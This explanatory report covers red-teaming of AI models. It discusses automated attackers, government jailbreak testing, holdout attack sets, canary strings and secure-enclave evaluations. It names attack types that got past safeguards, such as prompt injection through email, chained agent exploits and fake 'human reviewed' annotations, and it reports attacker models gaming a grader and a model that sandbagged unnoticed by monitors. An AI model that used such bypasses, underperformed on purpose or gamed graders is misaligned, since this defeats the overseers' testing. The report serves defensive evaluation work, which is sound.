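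OpenAI reports that the gains did not reduce GPT-5.6's general ability or make it refuse legitimate requests. Jessica Ji of CSET told MIT Technology Review that the results looked promising, but she expected human expertise to remain important. GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that need a long conversation or use images, and it has had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden knowledge. Its results are therefore more informative about an agent reading a malicious email than about a chatbot asked for help with a weapon.

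Engineers need to inspect samples of the attacks that GPT-Red generates, but they do not have to read every one. In some of the experiments, attacking models learned to write ambiguous requests that the automatic grader would count as successful attacks even when the defender had done nothing wrong. Training on these cases would teach the defender to satisfy a faulty grader.

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra, a later OpenAI model, underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If an attacking model performs below its ability, a low attack success rate will make the defender look safer than it is. The finding does not concern GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from an older model, but it is a reason to check automated attackers against human ones.

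Automation also creates a new secret to protect, because anyone who stole GPT-Red could keep generating attacks after developers had fixed the known ones. OpenAI uses it only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys. A particular attack may not stay secret for long, though. GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that was new to OpenAI's researchers, and a separate team found a very similar one at around the same time.

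### Classifiers and patches: rapid cycles with government testers

Classifiers and patches allow the fastest cycle of finding, fixing and retesting. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked this way with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test AI systems. The companies took part voluntarily. (A later section covers the agreements behind this work.)

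In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer on a user's behalf. The testers had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws that they at first thought an attacker could not exploit. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

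That speed is plausible because part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws. Engineers can stop an attack with several steps by blocking one it needs, even if the model is still vulnerable to another. But they had to see how the steps fitted together to know which one to block. If CAISI had reported the two flaws separately and left out the attack on the agent, OpenAI might reasonably have given both a low priority.

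AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on many forbidden requests) that could get past the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model without some protections, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

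AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to enforce its policies better, and some to train classifiers further. After testers found ways to get malicious content into or out of the system without triggering moderation, OpenAI changed the product's configuration.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic had the two institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for their attempts. The scores showed testers which changes brought an attack closer to success. During critical phases, Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every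 day.

Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws were found in total, but its examples show why engineers' view of an attack matters. Testers found that some false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text, got past an early classifier, and the company patched the weakness. Another universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges in a way that the classifiers missed. The company redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than just that disguise. A few examples may be enough for a patch like the first, but engineers need to understand why an attack works before they can redesign safeguards against it.

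Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in presenting the work as a success. The institutes support parts of it. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that testers had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has referred to "concrete security improvements" resulting from the tests. According to OpenAI, AISI also thinks the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the repairs to its biological safeguards, so readers can't tell how much stronger they became. It also used jailbreaks from AISI both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. If the same jailbreaks served both purposes, the measurement would overstate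 the gain.

Later cases show that the cycle is hard to finish before a release. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure measures effort, not how many jailbreaks remain. The company committed to reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing it and testing again, and to continuing automated red-teaming after release.

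Developers can also leave outside testers out of pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI receives Claude Mythos 5.1 only after release, too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that OpenAI might also keep a new model from the institute.

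### Holding back a release

If a developer has no adequate repair, or no time to test one, it can cancel or postpone the release, or let fewer people use the model. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI described programmes that reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. eWeek reported that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations in the United States. Both restrictions concern what the models can do, so they make sense even if no single red-team finding prompted them.

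A developer can delay training for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the environment where it trains new ones, and strengthened the barriers before resuming frontier training.

The people who make these decisions need to know what an attacker would gain, how often the attack works, how much skill it takes and whether monitoring would catch it. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced this kind of information. By the end of the intensive testing, developing a universal attack that evaded the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. Someone with the right expertise has to confirm such a judgement before an executive relies on it.

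### Do fixes protect against new attacks?

Training on known attacks often protects a model against similar ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested a defence that trains a model to process a disguised request internally much as it would process the plain version. In tests on five models, using harmful requests kept out of training, attacks succeeded between 12.2% and 73.5% of the time before the training, depending on the model, and between 0% and 11.2% afterwards.

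The size of the benefit depended on the method and the model. On one small model, the new defence cut the attack success rate from 63.2% to 2.4%, while a rival training method left it at 51.0%. These tests also used new harmful requests, but disguised them with fixed templates that did not adapt to the defence. The results show that a fix can carry over to new subjects, but provide much less evidence about whether it can withstand new attack methods.

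Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better than those who use a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, used considerable computing power to improve them, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human red-teamers beat the defences in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of attacks had never worked.

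The 12 defences used several techniques, so the study's results are not about adversarial training alone. The study also predates GPT-Red, which trains defenders against an attacker that adapts. In OpenAI's test on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6 and still succeeded less than 4% of the time. That is much stronger evidence of robustness than a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and an attacker with a different style might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it found new threats that could break existing models as it continued to scale up self-play.

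Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. OpenAI used forerunners of GPT-Red in training GPT-5.5, yet AISI got past that model's cyber safeguards in six hours. In 2022, Anthropic staff found that asking the model trained with reinforcement learning to play a malevolent character could produce harmful replies, a type of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

A fix that determined experts can defeat may still be worthwhile if it stops less skilled attackers or forces attackers to make enough attempts for the developer to notice. To find out whether it does, the red team has to attack the repaired system again, knowing what changed and free to adapt its methods.

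## Should the people who train the model see every attack?

The people who train the model usually shouldn't see every attack, at least until someone has measured whether a fix works. Engineers need attacks to learn from, but the model may learn to refuse little beyond the attacks it was trained on, so the red team has to withhold some for testing. Researchers do the same with ordinary data when they train on one part and test on another, called the holdout set.

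### A worked example

Suppose a red team has 400 attacks, gives 200 to the engineers and withholds the rest. The engineers train the model on their half, and the red team then runs both halves against the new checkpoint.

| | Disclosed attacks that succeed | Withheld attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| After the fix | 4 of 200 (2%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

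The fix lowered the success rate by 38 percentage points on the disclosed half of the attacks and by 18 points on the attacks that the engineers had never seen, so some of the improvement generalized, but less than half. If the red team had disclosed every attack, the executive deciding on release would have seen only the 2%.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* attacks is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 22% of 200 attacks, the interval is about 16% to 28%, which is far above 2%.

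The 22% figure applies only to attacks like the ones this red team wrote. An attacker who studies the repaired model and adapts to it may succeed much more often, as attackers did against the published defences in the previous section. Testing with withheld attacks can therefore supplement a fresh attempt to break the model, but can't replace it.

### Why the red team should split by attack family

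An attack family is a group of attacks that rely on the same trick, such as asking the model to play a villain or hiding the request in a cipher. Red teams tend to produce many versions of each trick. If they split individual attacks at random between the disclosed and withheld halves, most families appear in both, and many withheld attacks are close copies of disclosed ones. In the example, the withheld rate might then have dropped to 4%, and everyone would have concluded that the fix generalised, when the model had only learned to handle new wordings of tricks it had already seen. The red team should assign each whole family to one half at random, so that neither half gets all the hard ones.

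A similar effect occurs with benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training a model on duplicates of some test items also raised its scores on held-out items from the same benchmark. The study used coding and reasoning problems, so applying the result to attacks is an inference, but a plausible one, because rewordings of one jailbreak probably resemble each other more than two programming problems do.

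Attacks from the same family also make a test's estimate less precise. The interval above treats the 200 attacks as independent. Suppose they come from 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family. The standard correction divides the number of attacks by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 36 independent attacks and widens the interval to between 9% and 35%. A red team with a spare week will therefore learn more from five new tricks than from fifty new wordings. Red teams are likely to repeat similar attacks in practice. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the areas where harmful answers came easily.

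### How withheld attacks leak

The simplest way for attacks to leak is for the model to be trained on them directly. Someone may copy the wrong file into the training data, or the attacks may get there through the developer's own logs, which record every prompt a red team sends to the developer's servers. (The next section covers ways to run a test without revealing it.) Even slight exposure can matter. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. With a single copy, a model could reach a lower prediction error than they estimated was possible with the clean text alone. Their models had at most 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial models.

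Scores can also leak information about withheld attacks. Engineers who never see the attacks may still learn how each checkpoint performed on them, keep the best one and try again. After enough rounds, they have selected a model that suits those 200 attacks, without cheating and perhaps without anyone noticing.

Testers also reveal information about withheld attacks in conversation. If a tester tells an engineer to "look at what happens in Welsh," the advice is useful, but every withheld attack that uses Welsh stops being a fair test. This is hard to avoid when the two teams talk every week, as the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI did. A sensible red team writes down each hint and moves the whole family of related attacks to the disclosed set.

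Publication is the slowest way for information to leak, and Anthropic has already lost a set of tests this way. The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early checkpoint that sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a chicken company invented for an earlier experiment on misaligned AI. About 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment had entered the model's pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting, and the checkpoint had learned to make up the missing parts.

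Anthropic trained the model to answer the experiment's prompts as an older, unaffected model would, which removed most of the strange behaviour. The company thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts influenced the model more broadly, but it could no longer use the evaluations it had run on earlier models that were related to that experiment. It also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes.

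### What canary strings can and can't do

A canary string is a unique run of characters that authors put in a document so that developers can find the document and exclude it from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and other benchmarks adopted it. Some included the BIG-bench string in their own, so that a developer who filtered for the original would exclude their documents too. Developers can also use the string to detect a leak after training, because a model that can reproduce it must have been trained on text containing it.

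*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced a canary string. This shows that documents containing the string got into their training data, though not necessarily the test questions, since people also quote the string when they discuss it.

A canary string works only if the developer filters for it. Google instead searches its training data for the text of known benchmark questions. The post's author thinks this method is weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger, because it catches a question even if nobody included the canary. This matters because a person who copies a few prompts into a blog post will probably leave the canary out. The two methods miss different documents, and the commenter would prefer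 to use both.

Neither side mentions, however, that a developer can filter for a canary without seeing the withheld attacks it protects, whereas searching for the text of an attack requires having that text. Red teams should therefore put a canary in every file of withheld attacks, even files they never intend to publish. A canary doesn't protect against a developer who ignores it, or against leaks through scores and conversation.

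### How often can a red team reuse the same attacks?

Each time the red team reports how a checkpoint did on the withheld set, it reveals some information about that set. The number of results it can safely report depends on whether the engineers chose which checkpoints to test before seeing any results.

Take a single checkpoint first. If *n* withheld attacks are independent samples of the attacks that matter, the chance that the measured success rate is off by *t* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). With *k* checkpoints, the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting the result equal to a tolerable risk *d* and solving for *t* gives

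*t* = √(ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*)).

So with probability at least 1 − *d*, every one of the *k* measured rates is within *t* of the true rate. For 200 attacks and a 5% risk, *t* is about 0.10 for one checkpoint and 0.13 for 20. Even a thousand checkpoints would raise it only to 0.16. (The first figure is larger than the 5.7 points in the worked example because this bound has to hold whatever the true success rate is.)

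The calculation requires that the engineers had settled on all the checkpoints before hearing any results. If they choose each new version in light of earlier scores, the bound no longer applies, and the error can grow on the order of √(*k*/*n*). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe a procedure that produces this kind of error. Applied to a filter that has to block attacks and let through harmless requests that resemble them, it would go roughly like this:

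1. The engineers create many versions of the filter that make their decisions at random, so none is truly better than another.
2. They get each version's score on the withheld prompts. By chance, some score slightly above average.
3. They combine the versions by a weighted vote, giving more weight to those with better scores.

The combined filter does well on the withheld prompts because its makers weighted each part by how well it did on those prompts. On new prompts it does no better than chance. The expression √(*k*/*n*) leaves out a constant, so it can't predict the error in a particular case, but it shows how fast the worst-case error grows. Going from 20 questions to 80 doubles it. If the engineers had fixed the questions in advance, the same increase would raise the bound only from 0.13 to 0.14.

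Engineers are not trying to fool the test, and reused test sets have held up much better in practice than the theory would suggest. Feldman and colleagues point out that researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of the ImageNet competition, yet the best models still did well on newly collected images. Their own best deliberate attack on that test set gained only about three percentage points from 5,000 queries. For over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared rankings on a test set that participants could query repeatedly with rankings on one used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

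This is only partly reassuring for red teams. On ImageNet, a model chooses among 1,000 labels, while an attack either succeeds or fails, and Feldman and colleagues show that tests with more possible answers are harder to exploit. ImageNet's test set also has 50,000 images, 250 times as many as the 200 attacks in the example, so for the same number of questions, √(*k*/*n*) is about 16 times as large for the attacks.

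### Giving scores without giving away the test

A red team can make its attacks last longer by revealing less in each answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a gatekeeper, called Thresholdout, that stands between the analysts and the holdout set. For a red team, it would work as follows:

1. The engineers submit a checkpoint, and the gatekeeper measures its success rate on the disclosed and the withheld attacks.
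2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the gatekeeper adds a little random noise, it reports the disclosed rate. The engineers learn only that the withheld rate is close to it.
3. If the rates differ by more, the gatekeeper reports the withheld rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the gatekeeper stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, rates of 2% and 22% would give an answer near 22% and use one unit of the budget. Rates of 2% and 4% would probably give the answer "2%" without using any of the budget. The engineers therefore get detailed information only when they need it, after their fix has failed to generalise.

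Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Without Thresholdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate when the analyst checked it on the same holdout set. Thresholdout prevented this error, and it still let the analyst find a good classifier in a second experiment where some variables did predict the label.

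The mathematical guarantee is much too demanding for a red team. For 20 questions, an error of at most 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires more than a million withheld attacks, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiments. A red team can't simply copy those either, since they suited a holdout set 50 times as large as the one in the example. It can still follow the principle of saying little and stopping in time.

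*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains a simpler method, the Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Suppose the best version so far let through 22% of the withheld attacks and the margin is three points. If the next version lets through 20%, the algorithm still reports 22%, but if it lets through 17%, the algorithm reports 17%. This prevents engineers from accumulating tiny improvements that are mostly noise.

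A red team can be stricter still and answer only "not yet" until the attacks' success rate on a checkpoint falls below an agreed level, then retire the attacks. Because the answer is always the same, engineers can't use it to tailor the next version to the attacks, and the bound for questions fixed in advance still applies. After 20 versions, the measured rate should be within 13 points of the true one. A model that passes with a measured 5% could therefore have a true rate of 18%, so a red team that wants to certify low rates needs many more than 200 attacks. "Not yet" also gives engineers little to work with, and I expect few teams would accept it for long.

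### Does withholding leave users exposed?

The main objection to withholding attacks is that a red team that withholds 44 working attacks is knowingly leaving 44 vulnerabilities unfixed, and attackers may find them too. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance each week of discovering any given attack, independently of the others. Over six weeks, the chance of discovering a particular attack is about 11%, but the chance of discovering at least one of the 44 is over 99%. This is a serious argument when people are already using the model, because a better test score does not make up for harm done in the meantime.

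The objection is much weaker before release, when no user can encounter the failure. The red team can score the final candidate on the withheld attacks, then give them to the engineers in time to act on them before release. The engineers will need a new set of attacks to test the next fix.

After release, the decision should depend on the severity of the harm. The table gives one possible rule, with invented time limits. The red team and the developer should agree on the limits before testing starts, because being fair will be harder once they know the results.

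| Withheld attack | When engineers receive it | What the red team does with its test |
|---|---|---|
| Could contribute to deaths or other grave harm; works on a live product | At once, in full | Retires the family and finds another of similar severity |
| Equally severe; works only on an unreleased model | After the next scoring, and always before release | Scores first, then replaces the family |
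| Moderate harm; works on a live product | After the retest or after 30 days, whichever comes first | Replaces the family |
| Minor harm | When the red team retires the set | Keeps using it until then |

Replacing each immediately disclosed attack with one of similar severity keeps the test from losing its worst attacks. Without replacements, the success rate on the milder attacks that remain may be a poor guide to the harms that people fear most. Automated attackers can supply replacements easily, but if the developer has trained the model against the same attacker, the new attacks may be less unfamiliar to the model than they seem.

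For the less severe attacks, the red team can release scores without transcripts. Engineers who learn that 22% of the withheld attacks still work know that their fix is too narrow, and can write more varied attacks of their own. They will want a breakdown by type of harm, but rates measured on small groups are unreliable. If the red team divides 200 attacks into ten categories of 20, the bound for fixed questions rises to 0.39, so a category with a measured rate of 10% might have a true rate close to 50%. Each breakdown also gives the engineers more to tune against.

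### How banks test defenders who don't know about the test

European financial regulators have accepted a bolder form of withholding under TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other financial firms. Red teams attack live systems while nearly everyone defending them believes that any attack is real. The European Central Bank's supervisory guide (ECB, 2025) explains that these tests imitate the methods of actual criminals and hostile states to show how well a firm protects itself, detects intruders and responds. Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) reports that central banks revised the framework in February 2025 to match the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for such tests.

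A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible, with members who have the authority to make critical decisions, typically including a senior executive. Members should sign a confidentiality agreement if secrecy becomes difficult, and they tell no one else about the test. Everyone else at the firm belongs to the blue team, the defenders. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) requires the firm to exclude the blue team completely from preparing and conducting the test. A test manager from the authority, who is independent of the control team, can refuse to recognise a test if someone has compromised its secrecy.

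The active attack lasts about 14 or 15 weeks. Afterwards, the defenders receive at least a draft of the red team's report and write their own, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes the next step, purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders replay the attack and work through it together. NVISO, a security firm, puts the deadline for this at ten weeks after the active phase in its summary *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025). During the attack, the two sides may work together only in a limited way, in very specific circumstances and with the test manager's agreement.

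A weakness that the red team finds in a working bank in the first week may therefore stay unknown to most defenders for more than three months. Regulators evidently think the lesson is worth the risk, though they may be wrong. They limit the risk by giving the control team a way to find out what the defenders have noticed and the power to step in. If defenders are about to shut down critical servers or have called the police, the control team's leader should pause the test and deal with the problem, revealing as little as possible so that the test can continue.

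AI developers could copy the control team. A few people who don't train the model would know all the withheld attacks, apply the severity rule, and have the authority to call in the engineers or delay a release. Without such a group, either the engineers see every attack or nobody at the company can judge how dangerous the withheld ones are.

The final debriefing needs to be different for AI. A bank's defenders can learn every detail afterwards because the next red team will plan a new attack. An AI red team often wants to run the same attacks on the next checkpoint and compare the results, but the comparison isn't fair once the engineers have trained on those attacks. The red team has to withhold some families of attacks for longer, or accept that it can't reuse them for comparison after a full debriefing.

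### What AI evaluators do in practice

Government institutes and private evaluators have published little about which details they keep from developers. In their best-documented work, they tend to share details. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, gave OpenAI detailed reports on its jailbreaks. This makes sense when the goal is to fix a product quickly, but it leaves fewer attacks that the developer hasn't seen for testing the fix.

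OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. OpenAI counts a test as contaminated if close variants of its tasks appeared in training, or if a model with web access can look up the answers during the test. A red team that withholds its attacks from the engineers therefore also needs to make sure the model can't find them online.

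The UK institute's testers devised the jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI had supplied the malicious requests and could in principle have prepared the model for them. A developer's prior knowledge of a test usually makes its model look safer than it is, so a failure on requests the developer already knew is convincing evidence of weakness. If GPT-5.5 had refused every request, the result would have been much harder to interpret, and someone would have needed to try requests that OpenAI had not written.

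## How can testers and developers work together without showing each other everything?

A red team that wants to keep its attacks secret still has to run them on the developer's model, and the developer's servers normally record every prompt. The developer, in turn, worries that a tester with enough access could copy the model's weights or work out its training methods. The two sides can limit what the tester sees, put technical barriers around the rest, or share a conclusion without the information behind it. A contract has to cover any information these measures leave exposed.

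### Three levels of access

Charnock distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, then combines them into three Access Levels. The levels are meant to show what "appropriate" access for outside evaluators could mean under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

At Level 1, testers have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. They also get a version of the model without refusal training, checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and the option to turn the filters off. The developer tells them which dangerous topics the training data included and how well its filters perform. Testers can then find ordinary jailbreaks and many dangerous abilities, and the written reasoning helps them tell whether the model is refusing or doesn't know the answer. They will probably miss a backdoor,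 a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The developer's main risk is that someone misuses the version without refusal training or leaks its output. Charnock's general controls apply here: accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each tester needs, a log of who did what, and non-disclosure agreements.

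Level 2, called grey-box access, adds some of the model's internal numbers. Testers can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise begins its answer with "Sure". A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, while a tester with log-probabilities can read its probability from a single run. Testers at this level can also train the model further on their own examples, which may bring out abilities that refusal training had hidden. However, log-probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design, and a tester's training examples would help an attacker who stole them. Charnock thinks developers could offer Level 2 now, using controlled interfaces, secure enclaves, non-disclosure agreements and a division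 of duties among the testers.

At Level 3, white-box access, testers see the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). They also receive full internal test reports and the exact thresholds at which the filters act. This level gives testers the best chance of finding backdoors, hidden abilities and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), but it also carries the highest risk that a dishonest tester will reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including weights. Charnock therefore recommends that testers either use interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers or work on the developer's premises, with time limits and audit trails.

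Sources disagree about how often outsiders get white-box access to closed models. Charnock found no case of external evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests. They add that this access usually goes to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees, which may explain some of the difference.

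All three levels are designed for at least 20 business days of testing, and Level 3 for more. But the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with a week and a thousand pages of internal documents will not read most of them. Developers also can't make up for shallow access by handing over more documents, because even a full description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about.

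### Controlled interfaces and supervised rooms

The simplest barrier is an interface that lets the tester query the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer chooses which functions to offer and can cut off an account that makes suspicious requests. This protects the weights well, unless the tester can reconstruct something about them from very detailed outputs. But it doesn't protect the tester's secrets, because the developer can read the prompts.

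A developer can promise not to keep a tester's data. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "zero-data retention where needed" among the terms it has offered to evaluators. The tester has to trust this promise, and even an honest developer can forget to turn off a log. The two sides' precautions can also conflict, because the audit trail that would catch a thief may contain the whole test. A reasonable compromise is to log the account, the time, the functions used and the volume of data, but not the text.

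Some material is too sensitive to send over any interface. For this, Charnock points to practices from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, background checks on visitors and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. A developer can also lend the tester a computer that never leaves the building. The tester then can't walk out with a file, but can walk out with a memory of it, and people who test for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The room is a poor place for withheld attacks, because whoever owns the computer can see what the tester types. Supervision also takes up the time of staff who may be busy preparing the release. (The next section covers the 2026 pilots that placed outside evaluators inside companies.)

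### How a secure enclave hides both sides

A secure enclave is part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read them. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The manufacturer builds a secret into every chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The chip uses this key to sign a list of fingerprints of the software it has loaded. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the string. Checking the signed list is called attestation, and it lets a remote user confirm which software will handle their data before they send any.

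In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe as the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model that hid the model from the tester and the test from the developer. The tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. In outline, such a test goes like this:

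1. Google prepares the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the code that runs it. AVERI prepares the prompts and its own code.
2. One side starts an enclave on a rented server, here a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed list of fingerprints and compares it with the values it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
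4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It can black out secret parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Both sides read what the other has left visible. Nothing runs until both approve.
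7. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and sends the results to whichever side the agreement names. In this pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff judged them.
8. The enclave shuts down, and its memory key disappears.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester saw the weights, and Google DeepMind didn't see the prompts or the answers.

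Trask and colleagues report three gaps in the pilot. AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of Gemini's code, because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for an enclave is that nobody can cheat unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't read and ran the attestation service, so AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat on purpose. The pilot protects much better against accidents than against deliberate cheating, and accidents, such as a forgotten log file ending up in next year's training data, are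 probably more common. A future test could remove most of the need to trust Google by using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service.

Enclaves also depend on the chip's secret staying hidden. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted this kind of secret from a generation of AMD server processors, and cites a physical probing attack that obtained a certification key from Intel's enclaves. Someone with such a key may be able to fake the evidence that both sides rely on in step 3.

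The method suits a fixed set of prompts better than interactive red teaming, in which a person reads the model's answer, thinks of a stronger attack and tries again. The approved program can run a new attack that only changes the prompts, but an attack that needs new code needs a new approval. An enclave would therefore work best for scoring each new checkpoint against attacks the tester withholds. If one of those attacks proves dangerous on a live product, the tester has to reveal it to the developer.

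### What enclave tests cost

OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the rehearsal used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes, from writing and approving the test to returning the results. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, and its participants again found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck.

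Computing costs depend heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave that had no GPU. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by 22, so the test cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU, more than the 21.7 times given in the paper's introduction. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so a tester who uses it is not testing quite the same model.

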